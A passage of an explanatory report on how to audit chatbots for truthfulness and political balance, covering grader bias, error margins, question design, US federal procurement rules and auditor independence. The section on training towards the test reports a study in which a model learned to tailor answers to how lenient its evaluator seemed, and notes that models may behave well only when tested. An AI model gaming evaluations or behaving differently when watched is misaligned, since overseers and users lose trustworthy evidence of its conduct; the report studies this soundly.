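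A panel of judges from different companies reduced self-preference in the study by Pombal and colleagues but did not eliminate it. It also helps to use a judge from outside the model families being tested, since *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to related models. Abboud and colleagues took several of these precautions in their test of bias between countries. They used a Claude model to grade only other developers' models, repeated the grading with a second judge, and compared the results with human ratings. They also hid the countries' names from the judge, which had only a minor effect on the scores. An auditor can hide which model wrote an essay on voter identification, but the grader will still learn which side the essay takes by reading it.

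### The politics of human graders

Human judgements also depend on who is judging. In the approval study by Stray and colleagues, liberals scored the conservative case far lower than conservatives did, so a panel with twice as many liberals as conservatives would give it a lower average than an evenly divided panel.

The effect of annotators' politics depends on the task. For *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. The annotators' party affected how they classified a comment's subject, but had no detectable effect on whether they thought the writer was vaccinated or regretted it.

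Kappa would not have shown this effect. On the subject label, Democrats agreed with Republicans about as much as with independents (kappa was 0.51 in both cases). An auditor should therefore also compare how often each political group gives each verdict.

Political differences among human raters can carry over into AI graders. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) found that raters' politics influenced how they labelled comments on LGBTQ+ news, and that models trained on labels from one party's raters picked up some of those raters' tendencies. Developers who train a grader on human ratings should report the raters' politics as well as how many raters there were.

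### The margin of error

Suppose a model passes 95% of 1,350 mirrored pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all those that the auditor could have asked. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,350) ≈ 0.59 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±1.2 points.

But the pairs are not independent. Anthropic's test has nine pairs on each of 150 topics, and a model that writes uneven essays about abortion may also write uneven stories about it. The earlier adjustment for people in the same town applies here too: with m pairs per topic and a correlation of ρ between their results, the standard error grows by a factor of

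√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With nine pairs and an assumed correlation of 0.2, this is √2.6, or about 1.6. The margin widens to ±1.9 points, the same as for about 520 independent pairs. The true correlation could be higher or lower. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by 10% on another.

To compare two models, the auditor needs the margin of error on the difference between their scores. If their results are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). The table applies this formula to three of the scores Anthropic published in November 2025.

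| Models compared | Gap | Margin if pairs are independent | Margin with a within-topic correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) | 1 point | ±1.7 | ±2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) | 2 points | ±1.5 | ±2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) | 3 points | ±1.6 | ±2.5 |

The gap between 94 and 95 could be due to chance on either calculation. The gap between 95 and 97 exceeds the margin of error only if the pairs are independent. The gap between 94 and 97 narrowly exceeds it on both calculations, but the published scores are rounded, so the real difference could be little more than 2 points. Anthropic itself described the top four models as similarly even-handed.

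A paired comparison could be more precise. All the models answered the same prompts, and if they tend to fail on the same ones, some of the variation cancels out:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results. If r were 0.5, the margin on the gap between 95 and 97 would shrink from ±2.4 to ±1.7, and the gap would survive. Developers should therefore publish results for each pair as well as the totals.

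These margins cover only the error from sampling questions, including some of the randomness in the answers, and not the error from a biased grader or an unrepresentative set of topics. Anthropic also warns that results may vary between runs by somewhat more than its reported intervals.

With only 22 questions, as in Full Fact's daily test of chatbots, the uncertainty is far greater. If a chatbot got 21 of them right, it would score 95%, but the usual formula would give an interval from 87% to 104%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 78% to 99%.

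Repeating each question makes the average score more precise, but only up to a point. In an example by Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and even unlimited repetition can't cut it by more than two-thirds. By that calculation, asking 22 questions 70 times each gives about as precise a score as asking 64 questions once.

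### How the choice of questions sets the result

The Washington Post's 2026 test, described earlier, shows how much the questions and instructions can matter. *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias* includes a replication that removed the Post's conditions one after another. The figures show the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Test conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
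|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Replication without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Replication without any of the Post's system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| The same, without "fringe" questions | 16% | 0% |

The replication produced results similar to the Post's when it used the Post's original conditions. The final step kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded the question about conquering territory for resources, among others, and left 95 of the 150 answers. The rule is sensible for a test of mainstream disputes, but the writer chose it after the Post published its results, so applying it to new questions would be a fairer test.

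The scoring rule mattered just as much. Of GPT-5.5's 95 remaining answers, only 16% omitted the right's arguments, but AI graders using stricter criteria found that 73% showed at least some preference for the left. The Post's AI grader reliably reproduced the reporter's labels, matching them in 98% of cases, according to Schaul. But those labels only record which side's arguments appear, so they don't measure whether the answer prefers one side.

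Loaded wording can also determine the result. In one question, the Post asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach or "academic freedom" should prevail. Many conservatives would reject that description of their position, so an answer in favour of academic freedom is weak evidence of a left-wing bias.

Auditors can write their own prompts or collect real ones. Anthropic combined tasks such as essays and jokes with a list of topics. This makes coverage even, but the requests are tidier than those people type. Stray and colleagues used lightly edited questions from Reddit, but people had written these for other people rather than for a chatbot. Real conversations with chatbots would be the best source, but users would need to consent or the developer would have to protect their privacy.

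In the approval study, charged wording lowered the scores. However, *Beyond Western Politics* (2025), a study of 5,280 responses from six models, found more partisan bias with neutral, natural wording than with adversarial prompts. Its measure classified more than 91% of each model's responses as biased, which makes it hard to compare conditions. An audit should include both kinds of wording and report the results separately.

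The auditor must also decide how much each topic counts. The overall score is a weighted average:

overall score = sum of (topic weight × topic score)

Suppose a chatbot passes 70% of pairs on immigration and 99% on everything else. If immigration is 2 of 150 equally weighted topics, the overall score is 98.6%. If the auditor instead weights topics by how often users ask about them, and immigration accounts for 20% of political questions, the score falls to 93.2%. The choice of weighting alone changes the score by more than most of the gaps near the top of Anthropic's table.

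Anthropic acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public instead of equally. Weighting by use estimates what a typical user will encounter, but gives almost no weight to topics that matter greatly to a small group. It also requires more questions on common topics. In the example, immigration has only 18 pairs, so giving it 20% of the weight would widen the margin of error to more than 4 points. Publishing each topic's score and number of questions lets readers apply their own weights.

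### Conditions to fix and report

An audit result applies to a particular system under particular conditions. The auditor should keep those conditions fixed, or vary them deliberately, and report them with the score.

| Condition | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date | A developer can update a model without changing its public name |
| App or programming interface | The app may add safeguards, memory or instructions that the interface lacks |
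| System prompt | Even instructions without political content can make answers more one-sided |
| Web search | Search can supply a new voting deadline, but also a partisan source |
| Reasoning and randomness settings | These affect how a model works through an answer and how much its answers vary |
| Language, location and user history | A chatbot may adapt its answer to any of them |
| Number of runs | One answer may be unusually good or bad |
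| Single or multi-turn | A balanced first answer may become one-sided after the user argues back |

It is difficult to test AI models under the same conditions when the products differ. Anthropic tested the Claude models with extended reasoning off, GPT-5 with low reasoning, and Grok 4 with reasoning on. It also ran the Claude models with reasoning on and found no significant improvement, but that does not establish how the setting affects competitors' models.

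Repeated runs are necessary because the same model's scores can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models, as *evalci* (2026) notes. Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness setting to get steadier scores unless users will have the same setting, because this can change the model's average performance and even increase the variation between questions.

### A checklist for judging a published score

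A reader can use these questions to decide how much weight a score deserves:

1. What exactly earns a pass, and could a false, evasive or useless answer earn one?
2. Who chose the questions, and do they resemble what users ask?
3. Could the model have seen the questions in training?
4. How much does each topic count, and did the publisher release the topic scores?
5. Who or what graded the answers, and did the grader's developer also make any of the models under test?
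6. How often did the grader agree with people from each political side on the same answers, after correction for chance?
7. Did the grader catch planted failures and ignore harmless changes?
8. How many separate questions and topics produced the score, and does the margin of error allow for related questions?
9. Is the lead over a rival larger than the margin on the difference?
10. Do the model version, system prompt and other conditions match the product people use?
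11. Did the publisher set the scoring rules before seeing the answers, and report every run?
12. Can outsiders obtain the answers and grade them again?

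## What happens when the scores carry consequences

Most published scores for truthfulness and balance affect only a developer's reputation. A score can also affect the developer's income if a large buyer makes these qualities a condition of purchase, as the US government now does.

### Truth and neutrality as contract terms

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developer from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Neither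 principle requires a model to benefit its users.

The order left the details to the White House budget office. Its director, Russell Vought, supplied them in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test results;
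- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives pairs of political prompts as an example of such a test, but he requires no particular test and sets no pass mark. The guidance does not bar any particular model, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. A vendor could apparently meet the minimum with a model card that contains no score for truthfulness or balance.

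The disclosures still matter commercially. Vought tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies may also use the disclosures to compare bids. The rules exempt national security systems, models with free open-source licences and AI that contractors use incidentally. They expire in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

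Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and they have written the principles into contracts in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a standard clause issued in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a second in June. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version, which took effect on October 19.

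| Text | What it requires | How the government checks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order and M-26-04 | The developer must not intentionally build in partisan judgments that users cannot see | Vendor's documents |
| Energy Department clause | Default answers must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint | Vendor's bias tests, with compliance checked again each year |
| GSA, March draft | The vendor must make "commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful and neutral | GSA's own undisclosed tests, and vendor's documents |
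| GSA, final clause | The vendor must make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | Government's own automated tests, and vendor's documents |

The wording determines what evidence would prove a violation. A model's answers can show a political lean but not whether its developer intended one, so an auditor applying the order's wording would need records of how the developer trained the model. Mirrored prompts measure what a model does, so they suit the Energy Department's clause better. However, that clause protects every "viewpoint", including the view that the climate is not changing, so a vendor can satisfy both principles only if the department limits neutrality to disputes about values.

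The Energy Department tells its buyers to set minimum accuracy thresholds but gives no figures. Its clause is also unclear about who writes the bias tests, which it calls "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". A vendor that does not fix a violation in time can lose payment for the affected work.

Other departments have added their own instructions on buying AI, including HUD, the housing department. In October the Pentagon gave its buyers templates they can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The same model could therefore face several definitions of neutrality and meet some but not others.

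### When developers train towards the test

Once a score affects sales, developers have a reason to raise it in the easiest way. The score then becomes a worse measure of the quality it is named after, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

Suppose a chatbot treats opposing sides evenly on 80% of political questions, and a published test covers topics that account for a fifth of what users ask. The developer trains the model on those topics until it scores 99%. If none of the improvement carries over to other topics, the share of users' questions that it treats evenly is

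0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 80% = 83.8%

The score has risen by 19 points, but the treatment that users receive has improved by less than 4. If half of the improvement carries over, the other topics rise to 89.5% and the overall figure to 91.4%. Training towards a test can therefore do real good, and an auditor should measure how much of the gain spreads:

transfer = gain on new topics / gain on tested topics

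It is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

Grok may be an example of low transfer, in which changing a model's answers to particular questions does not change how it responds in general. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts that in July 2025, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk called the response "idiotic" and promised a fix, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead. When Brookings researchers later gave Grok two political quizzes, it had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since earlier testing, but a Pew Research Center quiz placed it on the left, as an "establishment liberal". The quizzes ask different questions, which may also explain the different results.

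In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model on prompts built from the categories of Anthropic's public test of even-handedness. They wanted to know whether a model could learn to be fair from biased examples if the training data described the bias, and were not trying to cheat on the test.

The researchers generated 3,240 new pairs of prompts from the test's 60 broad categories and nine types of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote answers in four editorial voices, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with strong answers for the voice's own side and weak ones for the other. The researchers trained one copy of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the prompts and answers alone. They trained a second copy with a correct label for each voice added, and a third with randomly assigned labels. They tested the copies on 1,350 pairs from Anthropic's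 set that were not used in training, and gave the second copy a new label, "UNBIASED".

| Version of the model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Original, without the biased training | 82.0% |
| Biased training, no labels | 49.8% |
| Biased training, random labels | 49.4% |
| Biased training, correct labels | 64.8% |

The labels reversed about half of the drop in score that the biased training had caused. Even the best trained copy scored lower than the original, so the study is not an example of a developer inflating a score. The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also closely related to the model that wrote the training answers, so Harris and colleagues treat the gains as evidence of the direction of the effect, not its size.

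An auditor who looks only for leaked test questions would miss the kind of training used in this study. A few thousand biased examples, built from the test's published categories, lowered the score by 32 points. None of them copied a test question, and the researchers had screened the training prompts for overlap with the test. The experiment does not show how far fair examples could have raised the score.

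The labelled copy had also learned to fit its answers to whoever was supposedly judging them. Harris and colleagues found the same effect in a second experiment, when they rewarded a model for agreeing with users' answers to simple sums. Without labels, the model accepted 47.9% of the wrong answers. With labels showing how easily the evaluator was swayed, it accepted 21.6% for a strict evaluator and more as the described evaluator became more lenient. In three of the nine training runs, the model did not learn to adjust its answers to the label. The researchers warn that someone could misuse the method to make a model perform well under weak oversight while keeping hidden faults.

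A model that can tell a test from an ordinary conversation may behave well only during the test, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it treats users.

### Published and hidden questions

Keeping questions secret makes it harder to train towards them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding bad ones. Critics could object to the Washington Post's loaded question about "academic freedom" because they could read it.

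GSA's March draft shows both effects. It allowed the government to test a vendor's system at any time with its own questions, without having to reveal them or its methods. It also barred vendors from training on government data, including the prompts, so vendors that complied would have kept the questions out of later models. But a vendor could have had its product suspended without seeing the answers that failed.

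EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations made a related objection to the June draft. They argued that it did not explain how to measure terms such as "objectivity", so a government using its own tests would have wide discretion over which models complied. The final clause drops most of the "unbiased AI" wording, but Will reports that it still lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time.

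Secrecy does less harm in a test of short factual answers, because people on both sides would accept most of the answer key if they saw it. In a test of balance, the two sides also dispute the questions and the rubric. An auditor should therefore publish the definition, the rubric, the grader's instructions and a sample of questions, even if the other questions stay hidden. Reviewers from opposing sides could inspect the hidden questions in confidence, and the auditor could release each batch after retiring it. A vendor facing a penalty should see the answers that caused it.

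Comparing a model's scores on the published and hidden questions is the usual check for leaks, but chance alone can produce a gap. For a model that passes about 95% of MASK's 1,000 public and 500 private examples, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

A larger gap suggests memorisation. But hidden questions that follow the published format would not expose the kind of training Harris and colleagues did, so the auditor also needs some hidden tasks of a different type. If the published test requires essays on voter identification, a hidden task might be to summarise a news report about it or to continue the conversation after the user objects.

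### Weights and pass marks

A buyer who wants a single ranking has to decide how much each quality counts. Suppose three chatbots have these scores out of 100:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 94 | 78 | 82 |
| Balance | 72 | 96 | 82 |
| Benefit | 74 | 72 | 85 |
| Average, equal weights | 80.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Average, 60% truthfulness and 20% each for the others | 85.6 | 80.4 | 82.6 |
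| Average, 60% balance and 20% each for the others | 76.8 | 87.6 | 82.6 |
| At least 90 for truthfulness | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| At least 75 for every quality | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Each chatbot comes first under one set of weights. A minimum score of 90 for truthfulness leaves only A, and a minimum of 75 for every quality leaves only C.

The ranking also depends on the scale. A point of balance is not equivalent to a point of benefit, so some auditors would rescale each quality to give the best chatbot 100 and the worst 0. With equal weights, the averages would then be 56 for C, 38 for A and 33 for B. A and B have swapped places, although their answers and the weights are the same as before.

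A combined score also gives developers an incentive to work on whichever part is easiest to improve. With equal weights, Chatbot A could take first place by raising its balance score by 10 points, without correcting any false statements. If balance tests are easier to train for than truthfulness tests, developers will probably work on balance.

These are good reasons to publish the scores separately. People also need different things from a system. An election office answering questions about identification documents might require a truthfulness score of at least 90, which would rule out B, while a debating club might prefer B. Vought similarly acknowledges in a footnote that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The drawback of separate scores is that vendors can advertise their best one and ignore the others. A buyer can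 prevent this by announcing its minimum standards before it sees any bids.

When a contract requires a minimum score, a small difference in score can decide who gets it. Suppose a test has 100 mirrored pairs and a pass mark of 95. A chatbot that treats 92% of all such pairs evenly should fail, but it has about an 18% chance of passing by luck. If its developer is allowed three attempts with fresh questions, the chance of passing at least once rises to 45%. A fairer rule would count every attempt and require the lower end of the confidence interval to reach the standard. This rule would need a larger test, because with only 100 pairs even a very good chatbot could fail.

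### Who does the auditing

Developers know their systems best and can test them with the real system prompt and real conversations, but they also have the most to gain from a good result. Under the Energy Department's clause, the vendor still runs the bias tests and provides summaries on request. Brookings complains that it is unclear how OpenAI and Anthropic developed their political tests, whether a developer could game them, and whether anyone outside has audited them. The criticism applies more to OpenAI, which did not publish enough for others to reproduce its test. Anthropic published its prompts and rubric, so Harris and colleagues could reuse them.

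Newsrooms such as the Washington Post choose their own questions and do not need a developer's approval to publish. But they have a commercial interest in the results, because they may be losing readers to the products they test. Brookings cites research that people click on fewer links when a search gives them an AI summary. Charities such as Full Fact don't compete with AI products for readers in this way, but they depend on donors and often have to work on a small scale, as Full Fact did with its 22 questions.

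Commercial firms can afford larger tests, but some, such as Arena and NewsGuard, also earn money from the companies they rate or from customers who want ratings. An auditor that depends on repeat business may avoid upsetting its clients, or may design tests that make its own product look necessary, though this risk does not prove that a particular result is wrong.

An auditor can reduce these doubts by naming its clients, charging a fee that does not depend on the result, and committing beforehand to publish whatever it finds. Developers could also pay into a common fund that assigns auditors, so that no company chooses its own. Developers would still control access, however. If a company refuses to share logs or system prompts, the auditor may be able to test only part of the product.

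### Political capture of truth standards

A government that audits AI doesn't need a vendor's business, but it has political interests. The only example of an "ideological dogma" in the executive order's neutrality principle is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left. Vought's memorandum left the example out of its version of the principle, but GSA's March draft put it back.

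The final GSA clause reassured some critics. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which joined EPIC's objection, says the clause leaves less room for political misuse than earlier versions. He adds that an official could still use the broad wording to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could call any content they dislike ideological and refuse to work with its supplier.

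So far there is little evidence that such pressure has changed the main chatbots. Brookings found no meaningful move to the right in any mainstream chatbot except Grok. But it ran its tests in 2025, before agencies had put the new terms into contracts.

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans and colleagues feared that political interests would take over the bodies that judge AI systems' statements and use them for censorship or propaganda. One of their remedies is a narrow standard that penalises only "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard would penalise a chatbot for giving the wrong voter registration deadline, but not for giving a defensible estimate of how voter identification laws affect turnout, even if the government disliked the figure.

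Another remedy is to have several evaluators, so that none of them has the final say. Another is to spread the work among many people, as Wikipedia, open-source software projects and prediction markets do, because large, scattered groups are harder to pressure than a single office.

Critics doubt that having many evaluators would protect much against political bias. People already accuse Wikipedia and universities of such bias, although both rely on many contributors. Open-source projects and prediction markets work best where events soon show who was right, as when a program crashes or a candidate loses, but no such event will settle why two social groups have different incomes. Fact-checkers can also favour a party without making any false judgements, by choosing which statements to check and how literally to read them. Each political camp might trust only its own evaluator and use only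 the chatbots that evaluator approves. A captured evaluator could do more harm than having no evaluator, because people would trust a certified chatbot more than an uncertified one.

Defenders of the idea reply that capture is a matter of degree. Most questions people ask a chatbot have little to do with politics, and even a biased evaluator may judge those fairly. They would judge the evaluator by how many wrong verdicts it gives overall and whether the alternatives do better. This is a good argument for standards on medicine dosages or filing deadlines, but a weak one for standards on voter identification, where a small bias could affect how people vote.

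Outsiders can test an evaluator for political bias much as they would test a chatbot. To check a government test for "unsolicited ideological content", they could take 200 neutral answers to factual questions and make two copies of each, adding a left-leaning remark to one and a right-leaning remark to the other. Reviewers from both parties would first confirm that the remarks were equally strong. If the test flagged 90% of the left-leaning copies and 40% of the right-leaning ones, the government would be enforcing one side's idea of neutrality. The government could allow this check without revealing its questions, because the outsiders would need only the test's verdicts.
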